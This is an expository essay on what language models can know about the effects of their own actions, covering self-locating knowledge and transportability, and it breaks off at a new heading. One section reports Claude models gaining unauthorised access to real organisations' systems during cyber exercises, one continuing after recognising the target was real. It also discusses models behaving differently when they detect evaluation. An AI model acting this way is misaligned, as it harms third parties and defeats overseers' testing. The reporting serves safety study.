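# What Language Models Know About the Effects of Others' Actions and of Their Own

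## How does a record of someone else's action differ from knowledge of one's own?

Large language models learn mostly from text, much of which reports what somebody did and what happened next. In recent years developers have also enabled these models to run commands, edit files, send messages and browse the web. A model that can do these things needs to know what will happen if it acts with its own permissions and through its own interface. Researchers disagree about how much of this it can learn by reading about other people's actions.

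An accurate record of someone else's action can still leave it unclear whether a language model should do the same. Suppose an administrator writes on a forum that her web service stopped answering and that restarting it cleared the fault. A language model that has read this post, or hundreds like it, now has access to a server with the same fault, through an account whose permissions the owner has restricted. The administrator had full rights on a machine she knew, and she had looked at the logs before restarting the service. The model's account may have no right to restart anything. Or it may have the right to stop the service but not to start it again, in which case following the advice would turn a fault into an outage.

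The post is a third-person record, which is a text or log that reports what another actor did and what followed. The model needs own-action knowledge, which is knowledge of what will happen if this system takes a given action in its present setting.

### How a language model comes to act

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it by human writers, and developers adjust it slightly after each error. Some early models were trained only this way. According to *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that warns of human extinction from AI, companies now also train their models to respond in ways they consider helpful, typically by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system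 acts, receives a score for the result and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. In imitation learning, the system receives no score and learns to choose the action that a demonstrator chose in the same situation. Pretraining resembles imitation learning on a vast scale, with the writers of the text as demonstrators.

A model becomes an agent when it chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code around the model that assembles its prompts, calls its tools and tracks the task's progress. A tool is a program that the model can call by writing a request. To fix the broken service, the model writes a restart command; the harness runs it under the restricted account and adds the server's reply to the text that the model reads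 next. The model and the harness therefore carry out the action together, and the same written command can have different effects under two harnesses.

Statisticians call an action that someone chooses to take an intervention, and write it do(a) to distinguish it from an action they only observe. P(Y | a) is the probability of an outcome Y among the cases in which a happened, while P(Y | do(a)) is the probability of Y if someone brings a about. The two can differ greatly because people usually have reasons for what they do, and those reasons may also affect the outcome. A contributor to the forum thread *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* applies this distinction to language models, arguing that they learn to predict a static dataset but need P(X | do(A)), where A is their own action, to deal well with users and the world.

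### The dispute over foresight

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose company AMI Labs is building an alternative to language models, said in a lecture at Brown University that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He thinks they lack a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action.

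Much of LeCun's argument concerns the physical world. The Decoder reported that, in a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, he accepted that predicting tokens works for language, which has a finite vocabulary, but argued that it fails for video, where the possible futures are endless. A server's reply to a restart command is text, so this objection does not directly apply to it, and the criticism of agents in general needs separate evidence.

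The best-known reply is that training text might itself contain causal information. One of its sources is Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causation, who used to hold the opposite view. Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder: what one can learn by observing, what would follow from an intervention, and what would have happened had things gone differently. In 2018 he placed machine learning on the bottom rung, with a proof that observational data alone cannot answer questions from the higher ones. In Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said ChatGPT had changed his view, because he had not considered that a program could simply cite causal information from its training text. He had tried ChatGPT on one of his own puzzles, in which two riflemen fire on a captain's signal and the question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held back.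 After some prompting, it gave an answer that he graded A+. He compared its situation to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who themselves learned from books. He still denied that ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, had a causal model, and he expected it to need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculation with the same structure.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model that learns by reading takes in data passively, but the data need not be observational. Scientific papers report experiments, and debugging threads report what somebody changed and what happened next, often with an explanation. The results of an experiment are still causal evidence for someone who only reads about it. A commenter on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a forum post about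 the interview, describes such material as units of information, decision, action and outcome.

However, other people made those interventions. The administrator's post offers more than a correlation because she restarted her service, but she performed the do(restart) under her own account and on her own machine. The information in the commenter's unit is also often missing, since people who post a fix seldom write down everything they knew when they chose it. Lampinen and colleagues do not dispute this. Their formal argument applies to an agent that can intervene for itself after training, and such an agent learns a strategy for finding things out from the record. The argument shows that text can teach something about causes, but not that a reader of text can foresee the result of its first action in a new place.

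This argument affects how dangerous we should expect these systems to become. LeCun, in The Decoder's account, holds that language models cannot truly plan and therefore pose no existential threat at present, whereas Adam Brown warned of systems that develop goals of their own and deceive people. Pearl ended his interview near LeCun's position, saying that ChatGPT's stupidity might be a blessing and that "maybe we are safe". This reassurance holds only if text leaves a gap in what models can learn, neither trial and error during a task nor reinforcement learning fills that gap, and a system without foresight can do no great harm. LeCun himself doubts the last condition, having said at Brown University that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. For example, an agent that stops a service it cannot restart does damage because it did not foresee the result.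 Poor foresight makes such accidents more likely, even though it makes a long, deliberate scheme less likely to succeed.

### Sutton and Patel

The fullest exchange on the question took place in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and Turing Award winner. In the interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel began with a common defence of language models, that a system would have to build a model of the world to reproduce trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed, saying that a system that mimics people is only mimicking things that have a model of the world. He argued that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Its training pairs situations with what a person did in them, implying that the system should do the same.

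Sutton's objection rests on the view that an agent's life is a stream of sensation, action and reward, and that its knowledge is about what will follow in that stream if it takes a given action. The agent can check such a claim against what happens next and correct it, for as long as it lives. He summarizes this view in a set of lecture slides as "to know is to predict experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes a paper in which he and David Silver foresee a shift from human data to learning from a system's own interactions. He told Patel that an agent gets its beliefs about consequences by doing things and seeing what happens. He also argued that the world is too big for anyone to put everything into a system in advance, and that people become useful in a job by learning the peculiarities of their particular clients and colleagues. An unfamiliar server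 likewise has peculiarities that an agent may need to learn.

Patel objected that a model will predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but said it would not have a prediction in any substantive sense, because it would not be surprised or adjust if something else happened. Patel thought models have this sort of capability in context, meaning within the text they have read and written during the current task. He gave the example of a model that, while working on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong and starts again. He added that predicting the next token is itself making a prediction and then updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's action, what the model should output, and not what the world will do in response.

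That last reply is too strong as a description of pretraining. The text includes terminal logs and bug reports, and in a log the next token is often the machine's response to a command. A model that learns to predict that response has learned something about the effects of someone else's command. Sutton is more accurate about what happens after training. When a server unexpectedly refuses a deployed model's request, the model may change course for the rest of the task, but its weights, the stored numbers that hold what it learned, usually stay the same. Sutton uses "surprise" to mean a lasting change, while Patel accepts one that lasts only as long as the context. Experiments can test whether models make even the temporary change reliably.

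They also disagreed about whether text is a good place to start. Patel proposed that imitation gives a model a prior, a set of reasonable first guesses, some of them right, that experience can build on. Sutton objected that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and he saw no such truth in the language-model setup because nothing there defines the right thing to say. Reinforcement learning does define the right action, as the one that brings reward. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could reason out from scratch how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but regarded such copying as a small addition to trial and error.

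In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, written that October, Patel treats imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous, with pretraining as reinforcement learning whose episodes are one token long. He grants that a pretrained model learns what a human was likely to say, but he cares about whether that helps it learn from ground truth afterwards. He points to models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through reinforcement learning, and he thinks nobody could have trained them to that level without starting from human text. Sutton had already set mathematics aside in the interview, arguing that one can compute the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the empirical world. Patel's other example, models that write whole working applications, is closer to the restart. He also concedes that developers do not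 specifically train language models to model how their actions will affect the world, and that the models do not keep learning on the job.

So Patel's argument depends on a second stage of learning, and the interview does not establish how much a model can foresee before that stage. Sutton is sceptical about language models, but he expects researchers to reach superintelligence by other means and considers it inevitable that digital minds or augmented humans will succeed humanity as it is now. His scepticism is therefore not a prediction that AI will be safe.

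### From "they did" to "if I do"

If the model has only the forum post, it first needs a general claim that holds for this kind of actor in this kind of setting before it has good grounds to predict what its own restart will do. "Restarting cleared the fault" describes one occasion. A more useful claim would be something like "restarting clears this fault if the cause is a hung process and the account may both stop and start the service". People rarely state such conditions in forum posts, because they and their readers take them for granted.

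The model also needs a correct belief about which actor it is and what setting it is in, which philosophers call self-locating knowledge. It might know that restricted accounts cannot restart services and still assume it has the full rights that people who write such posts usually have. In the discussion under *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, a GPT-3-era Alignment Forum post, one commenter suggests that a model M with enough general causal knowledge could make reasonable guesses about what happens when a model with M's properties starts interacting with the world, and that reinforcement learning on M's actual interactions would then improve those guesses. The reply is that this is plausible, though it is somewhat doubtful whether models will learn the necessary abstractions robustly. Even if the commenter is right, M has to know what its properties are and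 recognise that a description of a model with those properties applies to itself.

Lastly, the model has to treat its own choice as a cause of what happens next, not as evidence about the fault. Administrators tend to restart a service after seeing signs of a hung process in the logs, so in the records a restart is also a sign that the fault was one a restart can fix. The administrator's knowledge of the fault is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. A model that treats its own decision as the same sign will predict that the restart will work, even though it hasn't looked at any logs and its decision is no evidence about the fault. *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* argues more broadly that misleading correlations are especially likely to cause trouble when developers take a system that learned to predict and use it to make decisions.

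A model can meet any two of these requirements and fail the third. The failures may look the same from outside, because each can end in a confident restart that goes wrong, but they need different fixes. Better documentation about restricted accounts improves the general claim but doesn't help a model that wrongly believes it is an administrator. A command that lists the account's permissions corrects that belief, though the model will still tend to read a decision as a diagnosis.

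Much of the practical case for Sutton's position is that a log of the model's own earlier restarts already has the right actor and setting, as long as nobody changes the account or the harness. Pearl sees a limit to this. He agreed with Mackenzie that reinforcement learning trains machines on interventions, but said that without a causal model, a chess program that has compared two moves can't infer anything about a third it hasn't tried, or work out what would happen if it did both A and B. An agent about to restart a service for the first time faces a similar limit, because it has no log of its own restarts.

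## How does a model find out what system it is and where it is acting?

An agent that has never restarted a service may have read a lot about accounts like the one it runs under, but it can use that reading only if it believes that the account is its own. Philosophers studied beliefs of this kind long before language models existed. In their best-known example, from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he is making a mess. The trail grows thicker with each trip round the counter, until Perry realises that he is the shopper.

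Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in explaining why he stopped. If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have looked in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. With a longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi", he would still have needed to believe that it described him. It might even be false of him, since he might have shaved and forgotten.

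Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. In another of his examples, a professor knows that the department meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he believes that it starts now. Perry also describes a hiker who wrote a guide to the wilderness and knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but can't use that knowledge because he is unsure which lake he is standing beside. A model could likewise write an accurate manual for a server without knowing that it was logged in to that server.

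David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) gives a more formal account. Lewis treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and to believe it is to believe that one lives in a world in that set. Learning more facts reduces the number of worlds one might be living in. But a world can have many inhabitants, and a set of worlds can't single out one of them. Lewis imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. If the god on the tallest mountain found out, he would know more than before, although he already knew every true proposition. He would now ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain.

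More pretraining text therefore cannot supply self-locating knowledge by itself, but it can help. Lewis shows this with a case from Perry, in which Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building. Lingens can also see his surroundings. If his reading convinces him that exactly one person is seeing what he sees, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on floor six, he can work out who and where he is.

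A language model's closest equivalent to Lingens's view is the text in its context. If the model is reading a list of tools and a server's reply that only one kind of system receives, it can infer that it is that kind of system. This works as long as different situations produce different text. If a test and a real job produce identical text, the model, like the two gods, can't tell which situation it is in.

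Some philosophers deny that "I" raises a special problem. They treat Perry's supermarket example as an ordinary case of believing something under one description but not another. Perry (2022) still held in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally meant. On either view, an agent has to connect a description it has read with the account its commands will run under.

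### Is a label in the prompt enough?

The obvious remedy is to tell the model what it is and where it is acting. Developers and operators can do this in the system prompt they usually write, which the model reads before the user's first message. The prompt might include the sentence "You are a maintenance agent, and your account can stop services but not start them." The word "you" matters because if the sentence described "the maintenance agent" instead, the model would have to work out that it is that agent.

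Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, base a definition of situational awareness on this idea. They count a model as aware of its situation if it makes the same decision it would have made if explicitly told that situation. To apply this to the restart, one can run the agent with and without the sentence about its account and compare what it does. A match is weak evidence of awareness, though, if the agent would restart services regardless of what it was told about its permissions, because it would then do the same thing in both runs.

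A prompt may also give a model false information. An operator may copy the prompt from another deployment, or change an account's permissions without updating the prompt. Formatting can also affect how a model describes itself. *"As a Language Model..."*, a 2026 study, found that the chat template, the set of markers dividing a conversation into turns, switches a model's self-referential voice. Those markers don't indicate what the model's account may do.

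The list of tools is usually better evidence than the prompt of which commands the model can issue, because the harness will reject a call to a tool that does not exist. However, the list may include a restart tool that the account has no right to use. Results from the server are better evidence still, because they concern this account on this machine. If a model queries its permissions and the server returns only "stop", the model should trust that result over a prompt that lists more permissions. It still has to interpret the results, since a refusal could mean that the account lacks the right, that somebody has locked the service, or that the session has expired.

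### Learning about oneself from descriptions

Models also acquire beliefs about themselves in training. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) tested whether a description that a model had read in training could change its later behavior.

The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models (trained them further) on a small dataset describing seven fictitious chatbots. According to one description, a chatbot named Pangolin answers in German, but the data included no example of it doing so. The experimenters then gave the model a prompt with Pangolin's name and a question in English, and checked whether the model answered in German.

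Fine-tuning on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot had almost no effect. The largest GPT-3 model acted as described in at most 6% of tests across the seven chatbots, against 2% before fine-tuning, and the experimenters attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, it reached 17%. They also identified the chatbot by its maker, so that the model had to combine "Latent released Pangolin" with a separate description of what Pangolin does. The best model then reached 9%. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions well, so acting on them was harder than recalling them.

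These experiments show that general facts from training can guide a model's actions once the prompt specifies which chatbot it should be. They do not show a model working out its own identity, because the prompt supplied it. The effect was weak, but these were early models, and larger models did better in both families.

An experiment by Berglund and colleagues bears on how a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is acting might go wrong. They trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions attributed to two fictitious news outlets, along with other data that usually agreed with one of them. GPT-3 learned to repeat the more reliable outlet's description. When that outlet was right in 75% of cases, GPT-3 repeated its description 92% of the time. However, the test only required GPT-3 to recall the description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

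The other experiment used reinforcement learning, with a small reward for a positive film review and a much larger one for any reply in German. A model that had read descriptions of Pangolin found the larger reward and was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while a model that had not read them never found it. Afterwards, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the reward had made this behaviour largely independent of which chatbot the model was supposed to be.

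When developers collect the training data for a new model, few people can have written about using it, so most of the text about AI systems concerns its predecessors and competitors. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes several kinds of identity confusion that can follow. A model may give another model's name, claim another model's abilities, or refer to another service's tools and documentation. A wrong name may do little harm to an agent's work, but if the agent plans to use tools that only its predecessor had, its harness cannot carry out the plan.

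Later models got better at naming themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about whether they were Claude. Adversarial prompts still led models to misname their maker in *STEMMA* (2026), and most of these models named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google instead, perhaps because so much training text is about those companies' models.

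Even if a model knew its exact name, it would still need to find out where it was acting. The same model can run in thousands of harnesses at once, with different permissions in each. Developers can teach it during training that it is a Claude model, but it can only learn while running that the account it is using can't start services.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests several kinds of self-knowledge. Its tasks include reporting facts about the model's own situation and, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes, recognising when somebody is evaluating it. According to *As a Language Model*, base models, which have had only pretraining, scored above chance on facts about their own situation, and models trained to follow instructions scored noticeably higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates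 situational awareness with an instruction to answer in German if you are an AI and in English if you are not. To comply, a model has to apply the condition to itself. Answering in German shows that the model knows it is an AI, but an agent working on a particular server needs to know much more than that about the server.

Recent models did poorly on a more demanding test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models showed certain behaviours in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict those rates. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect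 one. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions.

Blandfort and Pawar then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and the correlation was 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. Frontier models understood somewhat better how AI assistants behave, but were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. Models did clearly predict less harmful behaviour when the question said "you" than when it asked about a generic agent. There were individual tendencies to know about, since the models differed greatly from one another in the evaluations of whether agents follow a policy. But a model saw only the opening state of those longer tasks, so its poor predictions may partly reflect how hard a long interaction is to forecast.

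Some earlier findings are more favourable. *As a Language Model* cites work from 2024 in which models predicted their own fine-tuned behaviour better than other models could. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* cites Betley and colleagues, who found that models could describe tendencies they had acquired, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without being trained to describe them. A strong tendency that experimenters train into a model may be easier for it to report than the mixture of habits left by ordinary training. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before.

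A model's character can also come to match the descriptions of AI it was trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned systems made their behaviour worse. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Reading about AI does not change a model's permissions, however. Even if a model has read many stories about agents with full administrator rights, its command to restart a server will still fail if it lacks the rights to run it.

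### Is this real or a test?

An agent may know its name, tools and permissions and still not know whether its actions affect anyone. Stopping a service on a disposable copy of a server is harmless, while the same command on the original may cut off customers.

Test environments often contain clues that a model is being tested. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that these include evaluation vocabulary, a tool for submitting an answer and unusually formal interactions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well twelve models could tell records of evaluations from records of real use. Its main score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81,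 and the frontier models also scored well above chance. The models differed in which clues they relied on. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 more often judged by the underlying task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more often treated explicit signs of an evaluation as decisive.

These models were judging transcripts given to them, which is a third-person skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore distinguishes this "prompted" awareness from "unprompted" awareness, where a model mentions during a task that it may be in a test. Unprompted remarks are better evidence that the model has applied its knowledge to itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam made such remarks in evaluations and in real use. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak evaluation, which tests whether users can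 persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model can act differently depending on where it believes it is acting. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and introducing reasoning about being evaluated reduced it. Researchers worry mainly that a model will recognise a test, behave well and then act differently once it is released, but a model can also do immediate harm if it mistakes real systems for a test.

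### When models took real systems for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the machines connected. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

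The account describes what each model took its setting to be, partly from the model's written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 began by treating a real company as the intended target. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It carried on every time, unlike Perry, who stopped as soon as he realised that the torn sack was his.

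Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that the setting might be real. It wrote that if this were the real internet, its plan would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." So it correctly foresaw the consequences of its plan in a real setting. It then concluded that the setting was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections and because the year on the machines was 2026. It never revisited this conclusion, and when outside automated systems reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted participants.

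An internal research model also assumed for most of its run that the machines it reached were simulated and that its actions were harmless. Later it noticed that one of the machines belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

Bayes' rule helps to show where Mythos 5's reasoning failed. For a piece of evidence e,

P(real | e) / P(simulated | e) = [P(e | real) / P(e | simulated)] × [P(real) / P(simulated)].

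The last ratio is the odds before seeing the evidence, and the prompt had made a real setting seem very unlikely. Evidence changes those odds only if it is more probable in one setting than in the other. Anthropic points out that such exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is weak evidence that the setting is real. An unrelated cloud account is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to appear in a simulation. Mythos 5 treated the year 2026 as strong evidence of staging, but it was in fact 2026, so real machines were likely to give that year too. The model probably made this mistake because its training text stopped at some date and gave it no information about how much time had passed since. Like Perry's professor, it lacked a belief about "now". Its failure to recognise the security organisations was also weak evidence of staging, since its knowledge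 of them could have been out of date.

The more harm an action could do, the surer a model should be that it is in a simulation before it goes ahead. Suppose that p is the probability that the setting is real, H the harm if it is, and G the value of finishing the exercise. On the simplest accounting, the action is worthwhile only if G is greater than pH. If H is a hundred times G, the model should stop unless it is more than 99% sure that it is in a simulation. A sentence in the prompt and an unexpected date do not justify that much confidence.

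*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident in September, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had received the same false assurance in January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or worse severity. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The company has an obvious interest in that interpretation, and it was arranging an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, but cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

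XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the cause, good behaviour in a test would be a poor guide to what the same model does when it believes nobody is testing it.

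Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope. An agent can check an address against a list of permitted targets without first deciding whether the machine at that address is real.

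## When does a result recorded for someone else hold for the model?

An agent that has correctly identified its account and server still has to work out what other people's results imply for it. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a trial from one city to guide treatment in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call this the problem of transportability. They ask when researchers can use experimental results from one population to infer a causal effect in another where nobody has run the experiment.

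In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect separately for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result may be wrong for them. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can weight each age group's result by that group's share of New York's population:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

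Here x is the action, y is the outcome and z is the factor on which the populations differ, in this case age. P refers to the population in the trial and P* to the population the researchers want to know about. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome among people of age z in Los Angeles if they receive the treatment, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are that age. Σ_z means that the researchers multiply these two numbers for each age and add up the products. The result, P*(y | do(x)), is the probability of the outcome if New Yorkers receive the treatment.

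The formula assumes that, at each value of z, the action has the same effect in both populations. It also assumes that the action doesn't change z, which is true if z is age but might not be if z is blood pressure. If z were blood pressure, the researchers would have to replace P*(z) with P*(z | do(x)), the distribution of blood pressure in New York after treatment. They couldn't learn that distribution by measuring New Yorkers' blood pressure before treatment.

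Researchers also need to know why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and that the skill has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers have more of the skill only because they acquire it younger, the Los Angeles result needs no correction. If they have more of it because they are older, the result does need correcting. The recorded data can look the same in both cases. An agent could make a similar mistake by assuming that accounts with the same name have the same rights. At the companies where people wrote the forum posts, an account called "admin" may usually have had full rights, but the agent's "admin" account may have very few.

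### The restart in numbers

The restart from the forum post shows how the formula works for an agent. All the figures here are invented. Let z be whether an account has administrator rights, and let y be that the service is running properly after someone gives the restart command. With the rights, this happens 90% of the time. Without them it happens 10% of the time, because the server refuses the command but the fault occasionally clears by itself. Of the people who posted about restarting, 80% had the rights, so the success rate in the records is

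0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

An agent that simply adopted this rate would expect a 74% chance of success. Suppose, however, that it knows that owners usually restrict accounts like its own, and it puts the probability that it has administrator rights at 5%. Its chance of success is then

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14.

If it then lists its permissions and finds that it lacks the rights, the chance falls to 10%.

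Listing its permissions once can save an agent many trials. An agent that ignored the records and estimated its success rate only by restarting would need about 100 attempts to measure a 10% rate to within six percentage points. An agent that knew the rates for both kinds of account could learn much faster. Even if it first assumed it was as likely as the posters to have the rights, two failed restarts would lower its forecast of success from 74% to 14%. But a failed restart may cause an outage, whereas listing permissions changes nothing on the server.

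The calculation takes the 90% and 10% as given. Forum posts may not be a good source for these figures, because nobody randomised the restarts and the 90% may partly reflect what people had seen in their logs.

### Where the method breaks down

If everybody who posted had administrator rights, the records would contain no restart from an account without them, so the formula would have no value of P(y | do(x), z) for the agent's kind of account. The agent could still infer from what it has read about permissions that the server would refuse its command. It would probably be right, but it would not be applying a result recorded for someone else.

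Gaps like this are likely to be common, because an agent differs from a human administrator in many ways. It may work faster, run as several copies and see only the output that its harness returns. Each difference that affects the result splits the records into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 groups, so even a large collection of posts may have none in the group that matches the agent.

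The agent may also be unaware of a difference that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams of causes and effects in which they mark each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both. If they mark every variable, the records are no help, and even with fewer marks, some diagrams have no formula that gives the right answer. They acknowledge that the method depends on knowing, at least roughly, where the populations differ. Suppose a server blocks any account that sends more than fifty commands a minute. Administrators typing by hand would never reach that limit, so their posts wouldn't mention it, and an agent would have no reason to put it on its list of differences.

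Such differences occur in real software. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, point out that the highest task priority is 1 in some interfaces to the to-do list service Todoist and 4 in others. A record that somebody made a task urgent by setting its priority to 1 could therefore lead an agent using another interface to give an urgent task the lowest priority. The agent could correct for this if it knew which interface the record came from, but people seldom mention the interface.

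The formula is harder to apply when the effect depends on who acts. Suppose an engineer asks a colleague to approve a code change, and she approves it within minutes because she trusts him. If an agent sends her the same message from an automated account, she might examine the change for an hour or ignore the request. The sender's identity could be included as a value of z, but the agent would then need records of how she responds to this particular bot, and there are none when it starts work. The formula is easier to apply to a server that checks only permissions, because it responds the same way to a person and an agent with the same permissions.

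### Combining general advice with a robot's own success rates

When the records contain nobody like the actor, developers can measure what the actor itself is able to do. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, did this for a kitchen robot. If someone has spilled a drink, a language model might suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is no help to a robot that can't operate one. Their system, SayCan, therefore made the language model choose from a list of skills that the robot had learned, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. It scored each skill by

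p(c_i | i, s, ℓ_π) ∝ p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i).

In this formula, i is the user's instruction, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, π is a skill and ℓ_π is the skill's description in words. The term p(ℓ_π | i) is the probability that the language model assigns to that description as the next step, and p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) is a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the skill from its current state. Their product is proportional to the probability on the left, that the skill makes progress on the instruction. If someone asks for an apple and there is none in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low score even if the language model gives it a high probability. After each skill, SayCan added the step to the text and scored the list again.

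The language model, Google's PaLM, had learned from text. The success estimates came from reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward of 1 when the simulated robot completed a skill and 0 when it did not. Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. SayCan chose a correct sequence of steps for 84% of the instructions, and the robot successfully carried out 74% of them. The figures were 81% and 60% in a real office kitchen.

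Without the success estimates, the language model planned correctly for 67% of the instructions in the mock kitchen. The estimates made the largest difference on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the current state, for example by asking for a can on the counter when the robot had already done part of the job. SayCan planned correctly for 64% of these with the estimates and 18% without them. A better language model didn't help. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with an older model, FLAN, planning success fell from 84% to 70% overall but stayed at 64% on these 11 instructions. They attributed most failures on such instructions to errors in the success estimates. Eleven instructions are too few to settle the matter, but we would expect this result if more knowledge from text can't make up for poor knowledge of the robot's own situation.

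SayCan's estimates were not quite about the robot's own actions either, because they described how well one set of control programs, trained by reinforcement learning, would perform a skill, while the robot moved under another set trained by imitation. The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and it leaves out any damage the failure does.

### Learning a tool from its documentation

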